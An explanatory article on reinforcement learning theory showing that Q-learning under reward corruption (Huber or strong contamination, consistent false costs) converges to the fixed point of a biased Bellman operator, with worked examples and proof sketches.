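# How corrupted rewards change what Q-learning converges to

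## Q-learning, the Bellman operator and corrupted rewards

Q-learning is an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions yield the most reward in the long run. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning it belongs to, a program (the learner) acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that its estimates converge, with probability 1, to the correct long-run value of every action, so long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. If someone replaces 1% of the rewards with numbers of their own choosing, the learner cannot tell and runs exactly as before. Under the usual conditions, it then converges to the exact solution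 of a different decision problem, which may be far from the correct solution.

### States, actions and long-run value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward there is a fixed number for each state and action, but work on corruption needs random rewards. Each time the learner takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward r(s, a) with mean R(s, a). The learner's goal depends only on R, but the learner receives only samples of r.

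The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 its value halves in between six and seven steps. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward from any course of action is at most 1/(1−γ).

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal action values, written Q*, assign to each state and action the expected discounted reward of taking that action once and acting as well as possible ever after:

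Q*(s, a) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here the process starts in s, the first action is a, the policy picks every later action, and E denotes the expected value. At least one deterministic policy attains the maximum from every state. Taking the action with the largest entry in the table Q* in each state gives such a policy. Ties are possible, so there may be several optimal policies, but there is only one Q*, as Watkins and Dayan point out, so the convergence theorems are about the table rather than the policy.

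The smallest example has a single state and a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the action's value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If we add a second action that gives a reward of 0.5 and also leads back, its optimal value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because Q* is the value of taking that action once and the best action from then on. Taking the second action forever would be worth only 5.

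### The Bellman operator

Summing infinite series is not a practical way to find Q*. The practical way goes through an operator named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which takes any table Q of guesses and returns a new one:

T*(Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the new entry for an action is its mean reward plus γ times the expected best entry in the state that comes next. Q* is a fixed point of this operator, a table that the operator leaves unchanged: T*(Q*) = Q*. It is the only one, because the operator is a contraction. For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂,

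‖T*(Q₁) − T*(Q₂)‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ denotes the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. Applying the operator to two tables therefore brings them closer together, by a factor of γ or better.

The proof starts by subtracting one updated entry from the other. R(s, a) appears in both and cancels, leaving γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between two maxima. The maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries, and an average can't exceed the largest value averaged. The inequality also implies that the fixed point is unique, because two fixed points a distance d apart would satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero.

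The rewards cancel in the first step, so they play no part in the contraction. Replacing R with any other table of mean rewards changes the fixed point, but the operator still contracts at rate γ.

In the one-action example, the operator is T*(Q) = 1 + 0.9Q, and its fixed point is 10. Applying it repeatedly to an initial guess of 0 gives 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 and so on. The distance from 10 shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. A guess above 10 also converges to it. For example, 20 becomes 19, then 18.1, then 17.29. After k applications from 0, the value is 10 − 10 × 0.9ᵏ, so it takes 44 applications to come within 0.1 of 10.

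Repeated application of this kind is called value iteration. Chen and colleagues show that in any MDP the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. They deduce that ln(initial error ÷ target error)/(1−γ) rounds are enough to reach the target error, or about 46 in the example. The number of states or actions can affect this bound only through the initial error.

### The Q-learning update

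Value iteration requires P and R, which the learner doesn't know. The learner instead has samples, each made up of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. Q-learning replaces R in the Bellman operator with a single observed reward, and the average over next states with a single observed next state. Because single samples are noisy, each update moves the Q-value only part of the way towards the result.

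In the synchronous form of the algorithm, a simulator supplies a fresh reward rₜ(s, a) and a fresh next state s′ for every pair of state and action at every step t, and the learner updates the whole table:

Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − αₜ) Qₜ(s, a) + αₜ [ rₜ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qₜ(s′, a′) ]

The step size αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the new sample. The first term keeps the remaining share of the old estimate. The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current table. This second part is itself an estimate, and using it as though it were data is called bootstrapping. An error in one state's entry can therefore spread to the entries of states that lead to it.

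The reward appears once in the formula, and nothing in the formula limits its size. In the one-action example, with the estimate at its correct value of 10 and a step size of 0.1, a genuine reward of 1 gives a target of 1 + 9 = 10 and leaves the estimate unchanged. A false reward of −100 gives a target of −100 + 9 = −91, and the estimate drops from 10 to −0.1 in a single step.

The asynchronous form doesn't need the simulator. The learner follows one continuous path through the environment. At time t it is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, receives reward rₜ and moves to sₜ₊₁. It applies the formula above to the entry for (sₜ, aₜ), with sₜ₊₁ as the next state, and leaves every other entry unchanged. A behaviour policy picks the actions. It needn't be a good policy, but it must give every action a positive probability in every state, and the path must keep returning to every state. Otherwise some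 entries would stop receiving updates.

Watkins and Dayan stated their theorem for updates of one entry at a time, then sketched why the argument still holds when the learner changes many entries at once. Updating one entry at a time along a single path, known as asynchronous Q-learning, is closer to practice but harder to analyse because successive samples depend on one another. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) identifies two quantities that govern its performance: how often the learner visits the rarest state-action pair, and how long the starting point continues to affect which pairs the learner is likely to visit (the mixing time).

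For both forms the classical theorems place two conditions on the step sizes:

Σₜ αₜ = ∞ and Σₜ αₜ² < ∞

The step sizes αₜ must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The choice αₜ = 1/(t+1), counting from t = 1, satisfies both conditions. In the asynchronous form, the conditions must hold separately for each state-action pair, with the sums taken over the visits to that pair.

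### Two models of corruption

False rewards can come from a faulty sensor or a broken log as well as from an attacker. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, mention measurement errors in autonomous vehicles, fake users who skew a recommendation system, and people who give biased or malicious feedback.

Write yₜ for the reward that the learner observes and keep rₜ for the genuine one. Without corruption the two are equal. With corruption, yₜ goes into the update in place of rₜ, and the corruption fraction ε measures how often they may differ. Theorists usually take ε to be below one half, because false rewards in the majority could simply pass for the genuine ones. The states that the learner observes remain true in both of the models that follow. (A wider attack, in which the adversary can falsify the next state too, is the subject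 of Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*.)

Huber contamination takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, trace it to 1964, when Huber considered samples from a bell curve mixed with a small share from an arbitrary distribution. Applied to rewards, it works like a biased coin:

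yₜ = rₜ with probability 1 − ε, and yₜ = zₜ with probability ε

The false reward zₜ can be arbitrarily large and comes from a distribution that the adversary chooses. Each coin toss is independent of everything else. In Maity and Mitra's synchronous version (*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, 2024), one toss per round decides whether all state-action pairs get genuine rewards or all get false ones, with each false reward drawn from a fixed distribution C(s, a). In their asynchronous version (2026), there is one toss per step, and the adversary can change the distribution over time and in response to past events.

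If the adversary's distribution stays fixed, the average observed reward for each state-action pair is also fixed. The distortion for each pair is then a single number, the reward bias Δ(s, a), which is the mean observed reward minus the true mean reward. It equals ε times the difference between the mean false reward and R(s, a). If the true reward is 1, the false reward is −100 and ε = 1%, then Δ = 0.01 × (−101) = −1.01. The average observed reward is therefore −0.01, which makes a good action look slightly worse than one that earns nothing. A small ε alone does not limit Δ, because the adversary can compensate for rare corruption with larger false rewards.

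Strong contamination gives the adversary more power. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it for a fixed data set in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The adversary inspects n genuine samples, removes up to εn of its choice and replaces them with arbitrary values. Maity and Mitra (2024) adapt the idea to synchronous Q-learning. Their adversary knows the MDP and everything the learner observes, and may alter all the rewards of a round in any way, as long as at every time t the altered rounds make up at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds.

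Because the budget applies at every t, the adversary can keep unused corruptions for later, but it can't exceed the budget and make up for it afterwards. With ε = 1%, it must leave the first 99 rounds alone, but if it waits through 99,000 clean rounds, it may falsify the next 1,000 in a row. A Huber adversary can't count on such a run, because it doesn't control the coin that decides which rounds are corrupted.

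Strong contamination is the more powerful model because the adversary sees the genuine rewards before it acts and chooses which ones to replace. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so that its true mean is 1. A strong adversary with a budget of 2% can replace the hundreds with zeros, except perhaps a few early ones when the budget is still tight. The learner then sees almost nothing but zeros, and no single observation looks odd. Under Huber contamination with the same ε, the coin flip that decides whether to corrupt a reward is independent of its value, so 98% of the hundreds get through. The Huber adversary can still bring the plain average down to zero by inserting a reward of −49 whenever the coin allows, but a learner with some kind of filter could discard these values because the genuine rewards are all 0 or 100. The difference between the models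 therefore matters little for ordinary Q-learning, which has no filter, but it matters a good deal when designing one.

An adversary who could choose which rounds to corrupt but had to commit before seeing any rewards would fall in between. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies this case, calling it oblivious contamination.

This ranking needs a qualification, because under Huber contamination ε is the average share of false rewards, not a cap. With ε = 1%, the first hundred rounds contain no false reward in about 37% of runs and four or more in about 2%. Even the first reward can be false, which the strong model forbids. Over a long run the share of false rewards settles near ε, so a strong adversary allowed a slightly larger share can do whatever a Huber adversary does. With that qualification, an attack that succeeds under Huber contamination also succeeds under strong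 contamination, and a defence that holds against the strong adversary also holds against Huber's. Maity and Mitra (2024) therefore use the Huber model to show that ordinary Q-learning fails, and the strong model to test their repair.

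## What the convergence theorems assume and what they prove

With γ = 0, Q-learning computes an average. The discounted value of the next state drops out of the target, and each entry of the table depends only on the rewards for its own state and action. Take one such pair and give its nth reward a step size of 1/n:

Qₙ = (1 − 1/n) Qₙ₋₁ + (1/n) rₙ

Multiplying by n gives nQₙ = (n − 1)Qₙ₋₁ + rₙ, so nQₙ is the running total of the rewards and Qₙ is their average. The initial guess does not affect Qₙ, because the first reward has weight 1 and overwrites it.

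Suppose the genuine rewards are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of n of them has standard deviation 1/√n, so the typical error after 10,000 rewards is 0.01. Now let an adversary replace each reward by 100 with probability 1%. The mean of the observed rewards becomes 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. Their variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99.99, so their standard deviation is about 10. The average now settles at 1:

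| Number of rewards | Average of genuine rewards (± one standard deviation) | Average with 1% replaced by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.01 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.001 | 1 ± 0.01 |

More data only makes the average settle more firmly at the wrong value, and it can even make a good estimate worse. In more than a third of runs, none of the first hundred rewards is false, and the average is still close to 0 at that point before drifting up to 1.

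The average converges to the wrong value because of bias, not because of the size of the fluctuations. Averaging removes noise, the part of the error with mean zero, but preserves bias, the mean of the error. A genuine reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability also has a standard deviation of 10, and its averages spread out as in the right-hand column, but around 0. It only makes the learner need a hundred times as many samples as it would with a standard deviation of 1. False rewards don't always cause bias. If the adversary's rewards were +100 and −100 equally often, the average would still converge to 0, only more slowly.

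### The target as operator plus noise

Averaging noisy samples of R solves the equation Q = R. Stochastic approximation, introduced in a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, extends this idea to equations of the form x = F(x), where the learner cannot compute F(x) but can observe it with added noise. The learner moves x a small step towards each observation.

For Q-learning with γ > 0, the operator F is the Bellman operator T*. The target of an update equals T*(Qₜ)(s, a) plus a fluctuation:

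wₜ(s, a) = [ rₜ(s, a) − R(s, a) ] + γ [ maxₐ′ Qₜ(s′, a′) − Σₓ P(x | s, a) maxₐ′ Qₜ(x, a′) ]

The first bracket is the error from sampling the reward, and the second is the error from sampling the next state (x runs over all possible next states). With this notation the update reads

Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) + αₜ [ T*(Qₜ)(s, a) − Qₜ(s, a) + wₜ(s, a) ]

For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability and leads, again with equal probability, to a state whose best entry is 10 or to one whose best entry is 0. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator gives 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The four equally likely targets are 10, 12, 1 and 3, which average 6.5 even though none of them is close to it.

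Both brackets have mean zero given the past. The second does because the past determines the table Qₜ and the environment draws the next state from P, so the bracket is a random quantity minus its own mean. The first does only if the observed rewards have mean R(s, a), which the algorithm can't ensure because it depends on where the rewards come from.

The second argument works only if the maximum is inside the average. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) point out in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* that having it there is the mathematical advantage of learning a value for each action. In the corresponding equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average, so replacing averages with single samples would give a result that is too high on average.

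The theorems require the reward error to have mean zero at every step, given everything that has happened before. This rules out some errors that average to zero overall. Suppose each sensor has a permanent offset, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The error averages to zero across sensors, but a learner uses only one. After many readings, the next reading's expected error, given those readings, is close to +1 or close to −1, and the learner's table will converge to values that include the offset.

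### What the step sizes do

The two conditions on the step sizes, Σₜ αₜ = ∞ and Σₜ αₜ² < ∞, deal with different errors. The first ensures that the influence of the initial estimate vanishes. Each update multiplies the weight of the old estimate by 1 − αₜ, and for step sizes below 1 the product of these factors goes to zero exactly when the step sizes sum to infinity. With αₜ = 1/(t+1)², counting from t = 1, the sum is finite and the product tends to 1/2, so half of the initial error would remain even with noise-free rewards and γ = 0.

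The condition on the squares controls the noise. A fluctuation enters the table multiplied by the step size, so it adds at most αₜ² times its own variance to the variance of the entry. If the squares have a finite sum, the total variance that later fluctuations can add shrinks to zero, which doesn't happen with a constant step size. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) works out the simplest case, in which the operator is a constant and the noise has variance σ². For a constant step size α, the mean square error settles at no more than ασ²/(2 − α). With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the right value with a standard deviation of up to about 0.23, however long the learner runs.

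### How the proofs combine contraction and averaging

Averaging alone can't prove convergence when γ > 0, because the operator's output changes along with the table. The older theory of stochastic approximation handled moving targets by showing that each step reduces a smooth measure of the error, such as the Euclidean distance, on average. As Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, explains, that method does not fit Q-learning easily, because the Bellman operator is a contraction only in the maximum norm ‖·‖∞. He therefore proved a new theorem. It concerns a vector x with entries xᵢ, an operator F, noise wᵢ(t) and step sizes αᵢ(t) between 0 and 1. If all entries are up to date, its assumptions are:

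- **Zero conditional mean:** E[ wᵢ(t) | past ] = 0 for every entry and every time.
- **Bounded conditional variance:** E[ wᵢ(t)² | past ] ≤ A + B·M(t)², where A and B are constants and M(t) is the largest absolute value that any entry has reached up to time t.
- **Step sizes:** for every entry, with probability 1, Σₜ αᵢ(t) = ∞ and Σₜ αᵢ(t)² ≤ C for a constant C. The choice of entries and step sizes may depend on the past, but not on noise that is still to come.
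- **Contraction towards one point:** there is a vector x* and a factor β < 1 such that ‖F(x) − x*‖ ≤ β‖x − x*‖ for every x, in the maximum norm or a weighted version of it.

The conclusion is that x(t) converges to x* with probability 1.

The variance bound may grow with the entries in the table because larger entries can make the next state a larger source of noise. If the entries are in the thousands, the values of possible next states can differ by thousands. Tsitsiklis's version requires only that the rewards have finite variance, while Watkins and Dayan required bounded rewards, so it covers more kinds of reward, including more kinds of false reward. The restriction on the choice of updates rules out a learner that looks at each reward first and skips the update whenever the reward is low. Such a learner would estimate the mean of only the rewards it kept.

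The proof first shows that the entries stay bounded, so the variance of the noise is bounded too. It then shows that the table eventually enters and stays in each of a series of shrinking boxes around x*. Take β = 0.9 and suppose that from some time on every entry lies within 10 of its correct value. By contraction, the operator's output lies within 9. Each update mixes the old entry with an output from this smaller range, and because the step sizes sum to infinity, repeated mixing eventually reduces the bound from 10 to nearly 9. The weighted average of the noise adds to this error, but it tends to zero because the noise has conditional mean zero and the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. From some time on it stays below, say, 0.45. Every entry then remains within 9.9 of its correct value, and the same argument applies with 9.9 in place of 10. The next box has size 9.801, and the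 sizes shrink to zero. The time the table takes to enter each box differs from run to run, and the theorem does not bound it.

Jaakkola and colleagues reached much the same result independently. They follow the error eₙ, the difference between the current table and the supposed limit, through the recursion

eₙ₊₁(x) = (1 − αₙ(x)) eₙ(x) + βₙ(x) Fₙ(x)

Here x is a state-action pair, Fₙ is the target minus the supposed limit, and the two step sizes αₙ and βₙ coincide in Q-learning. Their theorem says that the error goes to zero with probability 1 if there are finitely many pairs, both sequences of step sizes satisfy the usual conditions (and βₙ is no larger than αₙ in expectation given the past), and Fₙ meets two requirements:

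‖E[ Fₙ | past ]‖ ≤ γ‖eₙ‖ and Var[ Fₙ | past ] ≤ C(1 + ‖eₙ‖)²

The norm is again a weighted maximum norm. The proof separates Fₙ into its conditional mean and the remainder, and runs the recursion on each. The remainder has mean zero and averages out, while the conditional mean shrinks by contraction. For Q-learning with γ < 1, the assumptions are finite sets of states and actions, the step-size conditions, and rewards with bounded variance.

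Borkar and Meyn take another route, through a differential equation. When the steps are small, many of them pass before the table moves much, and over that stretch the noise nearly cancels. The table then follows the solution of

dQ/dt = T*(Q) − Q

where the clock advances by αₜ at each update. An infinite sum of step sizes means that the clock never stops. In the example with one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the equation is dQ/dt = 1 − 0.1Q, and every solution approaches 10.

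Their method also shows why the table can't run off to infinity. For very large tables the mean rewards are negligible, and the equation approaches one in which the rewards no longer appear:

dQ(s, a)/dt = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Its solutions shrink to zero, so the updates pull the table back whenever it grows too large, whatever the mean rewards are.

### Where the designer's rewards come in

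Tsitsiklis calls the zero-mean assumption "automatic" for Q-learning. It is automatic because of how he defines the operator. He works with costs, which the learner minimises, rather than rewards, and the first term of his operator is the expected value of the sampled cost, the same random number that enters the update. Subtracting its own mean from a random number always leaves something with mean zero. Translated into rewards, his theorem on Q-learning gives the limit as the solution of

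Q(s, a) = E[ sampled reward for (s, a) ] + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The theorem proves that Q-learning converges to the fixed point of whatever operator the data average to. It assumes, but does not prove, that this operator is the one the designer intended. The classical papers dealt with only one kind of reward, so they had no reason to distinguish the two operators. Maity and Mitra (2026) need the distinction, so they state the assumption explicitly. They assume that the genuine reward for each state and action is an unbiased sample with mean R(s, a).

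The proof by Jaakkola and colleagues shows exactly where a biased reward would get in the way. To check their requirement on the conditional mean, they subtract Q*(s, a) from the target. The mean of the sampled reward cancels the R(s, a) inside Q*(s, a), and what is left is γ times an average of differences in value, which is at most γ‖eₙ‖. If the observed rewards have mean R + Δ, the cancellation leaves Δ(s, a) behind. Now suppose the table happens to equal Q*. The error is zero, so the requirement says that the conditional mean of Fₙ must be zero as well, but it is Δ(s, a). The next update therefore tends to push the table away from the correct answer. The theorem can't be used to prove convergence to Q*, but it can be used with the errors measured from another table, the one that solves the Bellman equation with R + Δ in place of R. Then Δ cancels too. (Turning this into a theorem about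 contaminated rewards takes only a few more conditions on the adversary.)

The blog post *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* derives the same decomposition by tracking the error Qₜ − Q*. Each update has three parts: the true Bellman operator's pull toward Q*, a fluctuation with mean zero, and the bias Δ(s, a). Smaller step sizes don't help against the bias, because they shrink it and the pull toward Q* by the same factor.

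Q-learning has two other errors that are easy to confuse with the one caused by reward bias, which remains even as the noise in the table and the step size go to zero. The maximum in the target makes the estimates too high on average, because the largest of several noisy entries tends to exceed the largest true value. Under the conditions of the theorems, this excess disappears as the noise goes to zero. A constant step size also leaves an error, but Borkar and Meyn bound its mean square by a constant times the step size, so reducing the step size can make it arbitrarily small.

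### How fast the table approaches its limit

The classical theorems do not give a rate of convergence, and with the textbook step size of 1/(t+1) convergence can be extremely slow. In the example with one action and γ = 0.9, which has no noise, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/(t+1). After n updates the error has shrunk roughly by a factor of n^0.1, so cutting it to a tenth takes more than ten billion updates. With αₜ = 10/(t+10), the error after n updates is exactly 10/(n+10) of the initial error, so the same reduction takes 90 updates.

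This is a small instance of a problem that Qu and Wierman (2020) describe in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. With step sizes proportional to 1/t and no rescaling, the error bounds in earlier work grow exponentially in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Qu and Wierman avoid this by scaling up the step sizes with the horizon, using h/(t + t₀) with h at least 2/(σ(1−γ)), where σ is now a lower bound on the probability of visiting any given state-action pair after a fixed waiting time. A smaller σ requires larger steps because rarely visited pairs are updated less often.

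With such step sizes they prove that asynchronous Q-learning, run along a single path, reaches an error of η with high probability after a number of steps that grows as

1 / ( (1−γ)⁵ η² )

up to logarithmic factors and factors for how often the learner visits each pair and how quickly the path mixes. Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, had obtained the same dependence on γ and η for the synchronous form. Halving the error takes four times as many steps, and going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100,000. These are upper bounds, and a particular problem may need far fewer steps. Maity and Mitra sum up both results, together with that of *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, as a single rate: after T steps, the error is of order 1/√T with high probability.

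These analyses share the premise of the classical theorems. Qu and Wierman assume that the noise has conditional mean zero and replace bounded variance with the stronger assumption that no reward exceeds a fixed size. This excludes an adversary who can insert arbitrarily large rewards, but not one who always inserts 100. If that adversary's distribution stays fixed, the theorem applies with 100 as the bound on reward size, and the 1/√T rate describes convergence to the limit defined by the corrupted rewards. Similarly, the average in the averaging example approaches 1 with a standard deviation of 10/√n, so after a million rewards the true mean of 0 is a hundred standard deviations away.

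## How corruption replaces the operator that Q-learning solves

Maity and Mitra (2024) identify the limit of ordinary Q-learning under Huber contamination. Their theorem covers the synchronous form, with a fixed distribution of false rewards for each state-action pair. If the step sizes lie strictly between 0 and 1 and satisfy the two usual conditions, then, with probability 1, the table Qₜ converges to Q̃, the only fixed point of the perturbed Bellman operator

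T̃(Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This operator differs from T* only by the reward bias Δ(s, a). Q̃ is therefore the table of optimal action values for a decision problem with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards.

### The proof, step by step

Write c(s, a) for the mean of the adversary's distribution. The mean observed reward is a weighted average of the genuine mean and the adversary's mean:

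E[ yₜ(s, a) ] = (1 − ε) R(s, a) + ε c(s, a) = R(s, a) + ε [ c(s, a) − R(s, a) ]

The adversary changes only the rewards, shifting the mean reward for action a in state s by Δ(s, a). The simulator still draws next states from P, and the learner still discounts by γ. The learner is therefore running ordinary Q-learning on an MDP whose mean rewards are R + Δ.

Maity and Mitra's proof consists of this observation and an appeal to known convergence theorems, including Tsitsiklis's. We can go through Tsitsiklis's assumptions to see what the appeal requires.

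The perturbed operator is a contraction at rate γ, since the mean rewards don't affect the contraction. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, so Q̃ exists whenever the mean observed rewards are finite, however large they are.

The noise is now the deviation of the target from T̃(Qₜ) instead of T*(Qₜ). Its reward part is yₜ − (R + Δ). This has mean zero given the past, because the coin is independent of the past and the adversary's distribution never changes. If the genuine reward has variance σ² and the false one has variance τ², the variance of the observed reward is

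(1 − ε) σ² + ε τ² + ε (1 − ε) [ c(s, a) − R(s, a) ]²

which is finite if σ², τ² and c are. The step sizes are the learner's own choice, and corruption does not affect them. All the assumptions hold, with Q̃ as the point towards which the operator contracts, and the theorem follows.

Unlike in an ordinary simulator, a single coin decides for the whole table, so false rewards arrive for all pairs in the same round and the rewards for different pairs are correlated. This correlation does not prevent convergence, because Tsitsiklis's theorem restricts the mean and variance of the noise in each entry but does not require the noise in different entries to be independent.

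In the example with one action and γ = 0.9, inserting −100 with probability 1% lowers the mean reward from 1 to −0.01, so the perturbed operator is T̃(Q) = −0.01 + 0.9Q. The estimate converges to this operator's fixed point, −0.1, instead of 10.

### Noise and bias in the error

The three parts of each update in *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* give a recursion for the error eₜ = Qₜ − Q*:

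eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + αₜ [ T*(Qₜ) − Qₜ + Δ + w̃ₜ ]

where w̃ₜ is the noise around the perturbed operator. Δ and w̃ₜ enter the formula in the same way but accumulate differently. To see this, take a constant step size α and apply the recursion t times, as Maity and Mitra (2024) do in analysing their robust algorithm. For ordinary Q-learning the result is

eₜ = (1 − α)ᵗ e₀ + Σₖ α (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ [ T*(Qₖ) − T*(Q*) + Δ + w̃ₖ ]

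with k running from 0 to t − 1. The weights α(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ add up to 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which tends to 1 for any step size. The bias is the same in every term, so its weighted sum tends to Δ itself. The noise terms partly cancel: if each has variance v, Borkar and Meyn's bound of αv/(2 − α) applies to the variance of their weighted sum.

In the example, Δ = −1.01 and v is about 101. The weighted noise has a standard deviation of about 2.3 with α = 0.1 and about 0.22 with α = 0.001. The weighted bias tends to −1.01 in both cases, but this is only its direct contribution. The difference T*(Qₖ) − T*(Q*) also feeds earlier errors back into later ones, which brings the final error to −10.1.

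### An earlier result for consistent false costs

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already proved a similar result for a different adversary. In their setting, the learner tries to minimize costs, and each state-action pair has a fixed true cost. The adversary replaces it with a false cost, which is always the same for the same pair. Huang and Zhu call such attacks stealthy because this consistency makes them hard to detect. They prove that if the false costs are bounded, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the unique fixed point of the Bellman operator with the false costs in place of the true ones.

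Huang and Zhu's proof is simpler in one respect. Because each state-action pair has a fixed cost, the next state is the only source of noise, and that noise has mean zero whatever the costs are. The boundedness condition is redundant here, since a finite table of finite numbers is always bounded. It would matter if the adversary could change the costs over time. They point out that the recursion would then need a separate cost table for each step, but they don't analyze that case.

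The 2024 theorem shows that the adversary doesn't have to control every reward. Huang and Zhu's adversary may falsify the cost at every step, while Maity and Mitra's controls only a share ε of the rewards. The later theorem also covers random rewards, both genuine and false, and shows that only their means affect the limit. In the one-action example, an adversary of Huang and Zhu's kind could report a reward of −0.01 every time, and the estimate would converge to −0.1, as it does when a Huber adversary inserts −100 in 1% of rounds. A designer who looks through the log would find the −100s as outliers in the Huber case, but a constant −0.01 would look plausible.

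Huang and Zhu also observe that the correspondence between false costs and limiting tables is one-to-one, and that every table is the limit for some choice of costs. In terms of rewards, to make Q-learning converge to a given table Q, the adversary sets the mean observed reward to

Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

To make the estimate in the one-action example converge to 50, the adversary needs a mean observed reward of 50 − 45 = 5. Genuine rewards contribute 0.99 to this mean, so with ε = 1% the false reward must be 4.01/0.01 = 401. To do the same in a larger problem, the adversary needs to know the transition probabilities and the true mean rewards.

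The result extends beyond Q-learning to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of one fixed policy. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) studies the version with linear approximation, in which the learner estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of the state's features. Under standard conditions, the vector of weights r converges to the solution of Ar + b = 0. The matrix A depends on the transition probabilities, the features and the discount factor, while the costs affect only the vector b. Because convergence depends on A, the weights still converge under consistent false costs, but to the solution of an equation with the wrong b.

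### False rewards with infinite variance

Maity and Mitra (2024) let the adversary draw false rewards from an arbitrary distribution. Taken literally, this is too general, because the perturbed operator contains the mean observed reward and some distributions have no mean. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the average of n independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

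Suppose that γ = 0, the step size is 1/n, genuine rewards are always 0, and false rewards follow the standard Cauchy distribution. After n rounds, about εn rewards are false, and their sum has the same distribution as εn times one draw. Dividing by n leaves ε times one draw, however large n becomes. With ε = 1%, the estimate at any late round has a 50% chance of being within 0.01 of zero and about a 0.6% chance of being more than 1 away. It never converges, because eventually another false reward is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

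A finite mean is enough for the perturbed operator to exist, but not always for convergence. With step size 1/n and γ = 0, the estimate converges because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. Suppose instead that the step size is 1/n^0.6, which also satisfies both conditions, and that a false reward exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5 for every x above 1. Such rewards have a mean of 3 and infinite variance. In round n, the reward adds more than 1 to the estimate if it exceeds n^0.6, which happens with probability ε/n^0.9. These probabilities sum to infinity and the rewards are independent, so such jumps occur infinitely often and the estimate cannot converge.

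If the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a jump in round n by a constant times the square of the step size. The squares have a finite sum, so only finitely many such jumps occur.

This restriction does not reduce how far an adversary can bias the limit, because a constant false reward has zero variance and can be arbitrarily large.

### An adversary who keeps changing the false rewards

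The theorem also requires the adversary's distribution to stay fixed, which excludes some effective attacks. In one example, γ = 0, the step size is 1/t and genuine rewards have mean 0. The adversary divides the rounds into blocks, each twice as long as the one before (round 1, rounds 2 and 3, rounds 4 to 7, and so on). Its false reward alternates between +C and −C from block to block, so the mean observed reward alternates between +εC and −εC.

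The fluctuations around these means average out, which leaves the average of the means. Measured in units of εC, it is (1 − 2 + 4)/7 = 0.43 after 7 rounds, −0.33 after 15, 0.35 after 31 and −0.33 after 63. The swings do not die out. If the average is +εC/3 after n rounds, the next block contributes about n more rounds with mean −εC. After 2n rounds the average is therefore

( εC/3 − εC ) / 2 = −εC/3

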